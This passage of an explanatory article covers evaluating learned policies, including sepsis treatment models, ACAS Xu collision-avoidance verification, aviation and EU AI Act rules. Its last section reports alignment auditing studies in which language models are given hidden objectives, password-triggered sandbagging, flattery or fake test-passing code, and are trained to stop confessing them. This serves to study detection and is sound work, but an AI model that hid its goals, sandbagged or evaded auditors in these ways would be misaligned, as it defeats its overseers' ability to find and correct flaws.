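They also treated the AI Clinician as if it chose its recommended action 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% evenly among the other 24, so that no patient's weight would be exactly zero. But one mismatch still makes the weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, if doctors were equally likely to choose either action. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the few patients whose treatment came closest to the recommendations.

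Gottesman and colleagues counted those patients for their own policy, which, like the AI Clinician, used 750 states. Of 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for all patients, so they were not typical. Even if all 25 had survived, the true death rate could be as high as about 11%, by the calculation for a clean test record. A policy that always chose the doctors' most common action would have matched only 167 patients.

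The AI Clinician's advantage also depended on how the researchers modelled the doctors' decisions. When they repeated the estimate with 500 different models, the lower confidence limit for the AI Clinician exceeded the upper limit for the doctors for 66.4% of them. This is some evidence in the AI Clinician's favour, but not enough to settle a question on which patients' lives depend.

### Why giving no drugs scored so well

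Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models that the AI Clinician's developers had built. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same strange result with one of their estimators.

Only untreated patients match a policy of giving no drugs, and they tend to be less ill. In principle, the weights correct for this, because an untreated patient in a severe state is unusual and so counts heavily. But the weights can't do this if the records contain no such patient, and they can't correct for signs of illness that doctors saw but didn't record.

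In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the estimate for the no-drug policy covers only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician's estimate can't be skewed in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This shows that the AI Clinician isn't simply withholding treatment, but its estimate is reliable only if the patients whose treatment matched its advice were typical, which the argument doesn't show.

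The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, patients received the recommended doses more than 5% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues cite this to show that the policy avoids very rare treatments, but in the other 237 states, at most 5% of patients received the recommended doses. If 5% of patients received them at each step, only about 6 in a million would be given them for four steps in a row.

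The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the policy's advice is no stronger as evidence. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their learned policy, and deaths were lowest where the gap was zero. They drew the same plot for random doses and for no treatment, and the shape was much the same. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, and most recommended doses are small, so a large gap usually means the patient was very sick. Komorowski and colleagues add that their own plot averages the gap over a patient's stay. A patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little would therefore count as a perfect match.

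### A patient with low blood pressure

Jeter and colleagues also examined individual recommendations. The AI Clinician's code was not yet available, so they trained their own version on one-hour blocks of data from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. Its policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors'. They plotted its recommendations for one patient whose blood pressure was below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period. For a significant part of that time, the policy recommended no treatment.

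Komorowski and colleagues objected that the example used a single hand-picked patient and a different model trained on different data. They also found the case odd because the patient's doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little increase in vasopressor. These are fair objections to using the example as evidence about the AI Clinician, but it does show that a policy built in a similar way can have a high estimated value and still give alarming advice. It also suggests a simple check on the original table, which is to count the states with low average blood pressure for which the table recommends neither drug.

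Other criticisms from Jeter and colleagues were weaker. For example, they calculated that 83.5% of patients in the external database seemed to have sepsis, an implausibly high figure that would cast doubt on the test data. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the calculation left out more than 900,000 patients without sepsis, and that including them lowers the figure to about 10.4%.

The two groups also disagreed about whether the policy was interpretable. Komorowski and colleagues said it was, because a separate model trained to predict when the AI Clinician would give a drug relied mostly on sensible clinical measurements. Jeter and colleagues asked readers to imagine a policy that copies doctors except that it withdraws treatment from patients with many other illnesses. The same analysis would rank other illnesses as an important factor, which sounds sensible, but it would not reveal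 that the policy was harming those patients. Komorowski and colleagues defended the method as a summary of the whole policy but agreed that it doesn't explain the advice for an individual patient.

They also wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment and needed prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients during their care. The original paper had also called for clinical trials. The evidence supports that conclusion, which is much more cautious than the paper's title.

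### Vasopressin and the OVISS study

Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first and may add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, if blood pressure remains low. In a larger study with a narrower focus, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide when to add vasopressin. The study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), appeared in the medical journal JAMA.

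The design avoids several problems critics had raised about the AI Clinician. All the patients were already receiving norepinephrine, and the policy has only two actions each hour, to start vasopressin or not. Its reward includes blood pressure and other short-term measures as well as survival. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

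The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of the external patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug while patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine than when doctors started it. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care matched the policy.

External validation is good evidence that this association is not peculiar to the California hospitals. It is weaker evidence that following the advice saves lives, because the same bias could exist everywhere. If doctors across the country start vasopressin late in patients who are already dying, an early start will look beneficial in every database. The policy's advice also differed from the doctors' decisions on whether to give the drug at all for at least 56% of the external patients. Even among 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended the drug and doctors gave it, doctors started it in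 the recommended hour only 14% of the time.

Kalimouttou and colleagues tested how easily a missing factor could explain the result. They report an E-value of 1.46. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio (RR). The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, and inverting it gives an RR of 1.11 and an E of 1.46. A missing variable could therefore explain away the result if it made matching care 1.46 times as likely and reduced the risk of death by a similar factor. The model had no information on the source of the infection or how quickly doctors treated it. Prompt treatment of the source might well have an effect of that size.

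The result was also sensitive to choices in the design:

| Analysis | Odds ratio for death in hospital (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73–0.91) |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added, Pittsburgh data | 0.87 (0.75–1.01) |
| Discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 (0.79–1.11) |
| Two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks | Not statistically significant |
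| Equal weight for each part of the reward | Not statistically significant |

A doctor has no obvious reason to prefer one-hour blocks to two-hour blocks, so a benefit that depends on such choices deserves less confidence than the main analysis suggests. None of these results suggests that the advice is harmful.

Kalimouttou and colleagues explained the policy using SHAP values, a form of attribution. The most important inputs were the time since shock began, an organ failure score, the norepinephrine dose and the blood lactate level. Doctors would consider all four, so the explanation gives some assurance that the policy isn't relying on an irrelevant detail of the records. But it can't show whether vasopressin helped the patients, because a policy that reflected doctors' habits rather than the drug's effects could use the same four inputs.

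The study also compared the policy with three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 millimoles per litre. All three were associated with higher odds of death than the doctors' decisions. This doesn't answer Rudin's question of whether a readable model could do as well, because the rules used fixed thresholds and were not the best short rules an algorithm could find in the same data.

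Other specialists have been cautious. In *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care physician Natalie Achamallah told CHEST Physician that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions. SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* draws on another observational study from 2025 and concludes that the severity of shock matters more than arbitrary time limits. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, note that randomised trials have not clearly shown which drug is best to add after norepinephrine.

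Later accounts can also overstate the evidence. The OVISS researchers used only existing records, so no doctor in the study received advice from the policy. Yet the review *Transforming sepsis management* calls OVISS a "prospective validation study" in which doctors adhered more closely to the advice.

### Testing the advice on new patients

Neither sepsis policy appears to have randomised trial evidence that it helps patients, which weakens the comparison with aspirin that defenders of test records make. A doctor can't get this evidence by following the advice and watching what happens. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) points out that the effect of treatment on an individual sepsis patient is largely unknowable. Many patients would survive or die whichever dose they received.

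Imperial College London has registered an observational study of the AI Clinician in working hospitals. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists it as enrolling, and *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* gives a planned enrolment of 15 at two sites. A study of this size could find practical faults, such as laboratory results that arrive too late to use, but it can't show an effect on deaths. A randomised trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40% to 35%.

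Trials of the treatments themselves give a partial check. SAEM's *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026) reports that randomised trials have found no difference in outcomes between generous and restricted fluids in sepsis. The AI Clinician is therefore less likely to save many lives just by recommending less fluid on average. Its advice might still help if it identified which patients need less, but trials that assign the same strategy to every patient in a group cannot test that.

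The OVISS researchers plan to introduce their policy in clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. Researchers are still training new policies on existing records. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for steroid doses and validated it on another existing database. In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026) reviewed randomised trials of decision-support systems and observed that most research in the area develops models without testing them prospectively.

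A trial would also have to record what doctors do with the advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with critical care physicians, distinguishes between choosing a plan the AI mentioned, choosing one close to it and choosing something else. Experts rated the possible treatments for each case, so the researchers could judge a physician's choice without assuming that the AI was right. These ratings don't depend on finding past patients who received the same treatment, but they are limited by the experts' knowledge, and the best treatment for sepsis remains uncertain.

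## Proofs and approval rules for aircraft collision avoidance

An aircraft's path after a turn can be calculated, unlike a sepsis patient's response to a different dose, so developers of a collision-avoidance policy can simulate millions of encounters without endangering anyone. They can also sometimes prove that the policy will never give a certain kind of bad advice.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it issues one of five horizontal advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn or strong right turn. A weak turn changes heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second.

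### A table compressed into networks

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how the policy began as a table. Seven numbers define an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. A grid over these numbers has 120 million states, and the developers used dynamic programming to score each advisory in each state. This method works backwards, scoring an advisory by the states it could lead to, with penalties for near-collisions and unnecessary alerts.

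The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified aircraft computers can hold about 120 megabytes. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce the table's scores. The networks learned by imitation rather than by trial and error with rewards for avoiding collisions. Each training example paired a state with the table's scores for it, and training reduced the difference between those scores and the network's. The networks are still learned policies, because nobody wrote the rules stored in their weights. But their developers had a complete list of the intended answers, which developers of reinforcement learning agents almost never have.

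A small error in a score can change the advice if the two best advisories have similar scores. Julian and colleagues therefore put a heavier penalty on errors that lowered the score of the best advisory or raised the score of another. With this change, a network reproduced 90–94% of the table's turn advisories, compared with 72–74% without it. The network needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small networks. Each covers one combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation.

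The first set of small networks had 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 simulated encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. Plots of the errors showed that the networks reproduced one band of scores badly. In that band, the table penalizes ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course to collide, and networks have difficulty reproducing the penalty's sharp edge. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it to the networks' output instead, which reduced the rate to 1.56. They then found that the system adjusts the scores before using them, and that their training method had made the networks' advice too hard to change. Including the adjustments in training reduced the rate to 1.45.

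This is a good example of debugging, and it depended on knowing the right answer for every state. The final rate is slightly better than the table's, but the difference of about 21 near-collisions in 10 million encounters could well be due to chance. The networks reversed the direction of a turn more often, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7%.

### Splitting each unit into two cases

Simulations test only the states that come up in them. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, present a program that can prove a property for every input in a range. They tried it on 45 early ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 units known as ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

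ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Suppose a network has a single ReLU and its output is 3 − ReLU(x − 2). A developer wants to prove that the output is at least 1 for every x from 0 to 4. If the ReLU is off, x is at most 2 and the output is 3. If it is on, the output is 5 − x, which is lowest at x = 4, where it equals 1. The property holds in both cases, so these two calculations prove it for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

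With 300 ReLUs, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. Reluplex instead searches for an input that would break the property. It lets the ReLUs take inconsistent values at first, then corrects them. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after having to correct it repeatedly. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each ReLU can receive. In the example, if x could not exceed 1.5, the ReLU would always be off and would not need splitting. In the ACAS Xu networks, often only about 10% of the ReLUs had to be split. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the property. Otherwise, Reluplex gives the developer an input that does.

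One property says that a network should never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In symbols, if

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then Q(clear) > minₐ Q(a).

Here ρ is the distance in feet, and the speeds are in feet per second. The angles θ and ψ are the intruder's direction and heading, both in radians relative to the aircraft's own heading. Q(a) is the score for advisory a. Katz and colleagues treat the lowest score as best, while Julian and colleagues treat the highest as best.

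These are the results for all ten properties:

| Situation and required output | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out for 4 | 110 hours |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
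| Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: not "clear" | Proved for 42 networks | 3 hours |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | Proved for 1 network | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Timed out for 1 network | – |
| Large vertical separation after weak left: "clear" or weak left | Failed for 1 network | 11 hours |
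| Intruder near after weak right: strong left | Proved for 1 network | 28 hours |
| Intruder far away, in another network: "clear" | Proved for 1 network | 6 hours |

Reluplex proved six of the ten properties for every network tested. Two others failed. For one, 35 networks sometimes ranked "clear" last. Katz and colleagues judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so the fault was in the property. The other failure was a real disagreement between a network and the table, which simulations had already shown. The developers planned to retrain that network.

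### What a proof leaves out

The proof of the property about an approaching intruder rules out an absurd advisory but does not show that the aircraft would avoid a collision. The aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by only 3 degrees in that time.

The proofs also assume that the network receives the correct state. ACAS Xu allows for sensor error by considering several possible states and averaging the scores across them. A property that holds in each state may not hold for the average. Suppose the sensors leave two equally likely possibilities, and the lowest score is the best:

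| | Clear | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possible state | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Second possible state | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 3 |

"Clear" has the best average, even though it is not the best advisory in either state. A proof would have to cover the averaging as well as the network to account for this.

Katz and colleagues tested whether small input changes could alter a network's advisory, but only around five chosen points. At one of these points, a change of 0.05 could alter the advisory, but a change of 0.025 could not. They could prove a similar property for all inputs only on small networks. Reluplex also uses rounded arithmetic for speed. It checks the accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this check doesn't fully guarantee the results.

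Most of this research examines single advisories, although each advisory changes the aircraft's path and therefore the network's next input. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They divided the possible states into small regions and worked backwards from collisions to find the states that could lead to them. When this did not prove the system safe, they used smaller regions until they found cases in which the original system, without the division into regions, also had collisions. A sequence of advisories can therefore end in a collision even if each one satisfies every property that Reluplex proved.

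A proof also can't cover a requirement that nobody has written down. The ten properties concern one intruder, but the system may have to handle up to 30 by combining the scores for each. Simulations can reveal failures that nobody thought to specify, and Julian and colleagues' simulations included sensor error, so neither simulations nor proofs can replace the other.

### Replacing the network with a tree

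Another approach is to replace the network with a policy that is easier to check. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method for turning a trained network into a decision tree. Letting the tree control the system answers Rudin's main objection to explaining black boxes, which is that the explanation only approximates the model.

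VIPER first records what the network does and trains a tree to imitate it. It then runs the tree, which may reach states that the network never did, and records what the network would have done there. It adds these examples to the data and trains another tree. After repeating this many times, it chooses the best tree.

The examples do not all count equally. VIPER gives each state s the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

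which is the gap between the return the network expects from its own policy and the return it expects after the worst action. HIGHLIGHTS uses almost the same score to choose clips, and both can miss a danger the network has not learned. VIPER samples states in proportion to this weight. In Pong, it would pick a state where the worst move costs 10 points of expected return five times as often as one where it costs 2, so the tree has more reason to get the first state right.

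In Atari Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node decision tree that got a perfect score. Imitation without VIPER's weights needed 7,967 nodes to get the same score. The tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, not the screen image. Calculating how far these inputs could change without altering the tree's move took less than 3 seconds per state. Reluplex did the same calculation for a neural network that used the same inputs. It took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

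Bastani and colleagues couldn't prove that the Atari tree would never lose because they had no mathematical model of the game, so they built a simpler version of Pong in which the player only has to keep the ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests, but verification found that if the ball started near the edge, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. After the researchers either added a rule at the top of the tree or made the paddle slightly longer, verification proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than 5 seconds.

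Bastani and colleagues could write the missing rule directly into the policy, which made this repair much easier than the one KataGo's developers faced. However, the original network did not have this fault, so converting it to a tree had introduced it. The network may have had other faults that nobody found, but a developer should never assume that a tree is as safe as the network it imitates. A proof about the tree also does not apply to the network.

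Bastani and colleagues found another gap between score and behaviour in a task where a moving cart has to balance a pole. Both the network and its tree had perfect scores, but neither was stable. A stable controller makes the pole settle upright. The reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height. Bastani and colleagues then trained a tree to imitate a different controller, one designed for stability. They verified that this tree was stable within a small region around the upright position, using a close approximation of the cart's physics.

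The main objection to VIPER is that a computer can easily verify a tree that a person can't understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism, noting that people can always trace the rules behind one action but can't work through a deep tree themselves. The 769-node Pong tree has 385 possible endpoints. For a simulated running robot, VIPER needed 9,757 nodes and still scored about 4% less than the network. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best balance between size and performance, so some could be smaller without performing worse.

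Trees did not work well for ACAS Xu either. Ordinary decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave different advice from the table in more than 6% of states, compared with 2% for the single 2.4-megabyte network. Julian and colleagues did not use VIPER's weighting, so a better tree may be possible, but their result suggests that a readable policy will not always perform as well. Developers may also be able to avoid the network altogether by compressing the table into a graph of yes-or-no decisions, as *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes.

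### Blocking unsafe actions

A shield leaves the learned policy as it is and blocks actions that are too dangerous. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to build one and explain its decisions. The developer supplies a model of the environment and a safety rule, such as "never hit another car". A program then calculates the risk of each action:

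risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) × risk(s′, h − 1)

This is the probability of breaking the rule within h steps if the agent takes action a in state s and then always takes the safest available action. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and the sum covers every possible next state. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than the developer's chosen limit. If every action exceeds the limit, the shield allows only the least risky one.

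In one example, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in the ice and has a 5% chance of slipping whenever it moves. The risk limit is 7.5%. At one position, moving north carries a risk of at least 8%, so the shield blocks that move.

The limit applies to each action, so a developer who wants to limit the risk of a whole run would need a stricter shield. If an agent takes ten permitted actions that each carry a 5% chance of falling in and otherwise return it to safety, its chance of falling in at some point is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Rieder and colleagues avoided this problem in their driving example by setting the limit to zero, which works where a completely safe action is available.

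A shield may be as hard to understand as the agent, because it is usually a large table. In a three-lane driving task, the table had 232,216 entries. Rieder and colleagues reduced it to a tree with 555 nodes, then divided the explanation into levels. A 57-node tree shows whether the current situation is safe, and smaller trees, averaging 45 nodes, show which actions are allowed. If the shield blocks an action, the user can also see a sequence of events that could lead from that action to an accident.

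These explanations cover the shield, not the agent's reasons for choosing an action, so they would not reveal that an agent was safely pursuing the wrong goal. Rieder and colleagues measured how understandable the trees were by their size and left a user study to future work. The guarantee also depends on the model. If the ice is more slippery than the developer assumed, the shield may allow actions that exceed the limit.

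### The current limits of verification

Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Tools have continued to develop since Reluplex. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of test problems. But faster tools would not help developers specify what to prove. A developer can define "an intruder within 1,800 feet" exactly, but defining every image that contains a pedestrian is much harder. Proving that a policy is safe over time also requires a model of its environment, and no such model exists for a patient with sepsis or for the whole internet.

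### What aviation regulators ask for

In its published guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats learning assurance and explainability as separate parts of making AI trustworthy. Learning assurance is evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the model performs as required on new inputs. It includes checks on the data, the training and the finished model. Developers also have to define the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, which for ACAS Xu would include the range of distances and speeds.

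EASA uses "explainability" to mean giving people, when they need it, understandable and reliable information about how a system produces its results. Engineers and accident investigators need enough detail to find a fault, while a pilot needs information usable within seconds. A Reluplex proof could contribute to learning assurance, but it would not help a pilot decide whether to follow an advisory.

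EASA is now turning this approach into rules. It published proposal NPA 2025-07 in November 2025, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them in a team. A drone that followed its own advisories without human supervision would probably fall outside both categories. EASA opened the proposal to comments for three months and planned a second for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the requirements will depend on how much authority a system has and how its failure would affect safety.

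Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the proposal applies to supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA will extend it to reinforcement learning later. The ACAS Xu networks would count as supervised learning because they imitate a table. The proposal would not yet cover a network with the same structure that had learned by trial and error. There is a practical reason for this difference, since an assessor can examine the fixed data used to train the ACAS Xu networks, while a network trained by trial and error would have generated its own data as it learned.

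In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from systems that keep learning in use. It favours introducing AI gradually, beginning with lower-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan and does not itself require anyone to inspect a network.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Developers must provide instructions that cover matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice problems, interpret its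 output, and override or stop it.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed these duties when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

The two articles do not apply directly to aircraft. Instead, Article 108 requires EU lawmakers to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules. EASA presents its proposal as a response to those requirements. Aviation developers will therefore have to follow EASA's version once it is final.

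"Transparency" in these rules can refer to very different things:

| What the developer provides | Who mainly uses it | Example for collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Regulators and operators | Training data, test results and the conditions covered |
| Explanations during use | Pilots | Which intruder caused the alert and how close it is |
| Evidence about the model's internals | Engineers and assessors | A proof calculated from the network's weights |

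Articles 13 and 14 mainly concern documents and explanations during use. A developer could provide both without anyone examining the network's internal calculations. When the Act requires an outside body to assess a system, Annex VII lets that body obtain the trained model and its parameters, but only if this is necessary and all other reasonable ways of checking the system have proved insufficient.

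## Auditing language models with planted behaviours

An assessor who obtains a model's parameters still needs to know how likely an examination of them is to reveal a flaw. Assessors can't measure this on ordinary models, because when an examination finds nothing, the model may be sound or the examiner may have missed something. Researchers therefore plant a flaw themselves by fine-tuning a language model (training an existing model further) until it has some unwanted behaviour. They then give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. The share of flawed models in which the auditors find the behaviour is the detection rate, which assessors need to judge how far to trust a report that finds no flaw.

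### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known of these auditing games, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They first trained it on documents describing 52 invented errors, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or give a country's population in brackets. They then trained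 it to exploit most of these errors, and finally to resist questions about its motives. One invented error was that reward models gave extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour, which made concealment part of the objective. The rebuilt model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours it was trained on.

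One black-box method for auditing such a model has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Another has it complete a sentence about why "the assistant" is behaving strangely. On the original model, the first method revealed something about the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. They almost never worked on the rebuilt model after it was trained not to confess.

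A white-box method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In the rebuilt model, one feature became active when the model recommended a film, quoted a population or exploited various other errors. The researchers already knew the objective when they found this feature and were unsure whether it would have helped an auditor. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical text such as chemistry terms, so an auditor might well have ignored it.

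People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes software agents that can repeat the game as often as researchers like. A single agent found the objective that Marks and colleagues had hidden 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search of the model's training data. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

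### False alarms

An auditing game needs sound models as well as flawed ones to measure how often auditors accuse a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included both. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they scored lower on ability tests than they could have. The sound models had harmless oddities, such as a habit of using double negatives.

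The auditors misclassified most of the models and wrongly flagged some of the sound ones. Reading transcripts was unreliable, partly because the harmless oddities looked suspicious. Linear probes for deception, which read the model's internal activity, were more promising, but double negatives could also trigger them.

Training each model on a single correct answer from the test was the most effective method. It restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. The researchers had made the sandbagging depend on a password, and Taylor and colleagues warn that this kind may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises in other ways.

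### Fifty-six models in AuditBench

AuditBench has enough flawed models to compare auditing tools statistically. Its 14 planted behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and presenting code as a complete solution when it only matches the expected test answers. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess to it.

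To plant the behaviour, they trained one version of the model on transcripts of 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other version on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a model had shown the behaviour.

To train the models not to confess, the researchers first got them to reveal their behaviours, then had another language model rewrite those replies to remove the confessions. The milder method trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies, and the stronger one, called KTO, also trained them to avoid the original confessions. In a blog summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, the models revealed their behaviours on about 51% of test prompts if they had learned them from documents and 9% if they had learned them from transcripts. KTO reduced these figures to about 2% and 1%.

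The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model checked whether any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

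Three of the black-box tools changed how the model produced text. Prefilling supplied the first words of its reply, user sampling had it write the user's next message, and text completion had it continue a passage outside the chat format. In the versions with scaffolding, an auxiliary model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran them all and gave the investigator the results. These are the overall success rates:

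| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with scaffolding | 51.6% |
| User sampling with scaffolding | 53.2% |
| Text completion with scaffolding | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering is a white-box tool that shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads. The other four white-box tools were steering based on confessions, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens translates activity in a middle layer into likely words, and activation oracles are language models trained to describe such activity.

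The average effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Source of the planted behaviour | Training against confession | Average change with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Milder | Less than 1 percentage point |
| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

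Training on documents exposes a model to written descriptions of its behaviour, which a tool can elicit by prompting the model to continue a document. Text completion with scaffolding found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training and 82.6% of runs on those with KTO. Transcripts only show the behaviour being performed, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on models trained with transcripts and KTO. Someone who tested these tools only on document-trained models would greatly overestimate how well they work.

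Black-box tools did best here, but the comparison probably understates what white-box access could offer. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracles used the same 50 generic prompts, while the scaffolded tools could generate prompts to test a suspicion. A white-box tool that examined the model's activations on those more varied prompts might do better.

AuditBench also measures detection but not false alarms. Every model has a planted behaviour, and the investigator succeeds if one of ten guesses is right, even if the other nine are wrong. A developer therefore can't use the 58% figure to work out how much to trust any one guess.

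### When the investigator has the evidence and misses the behaviour

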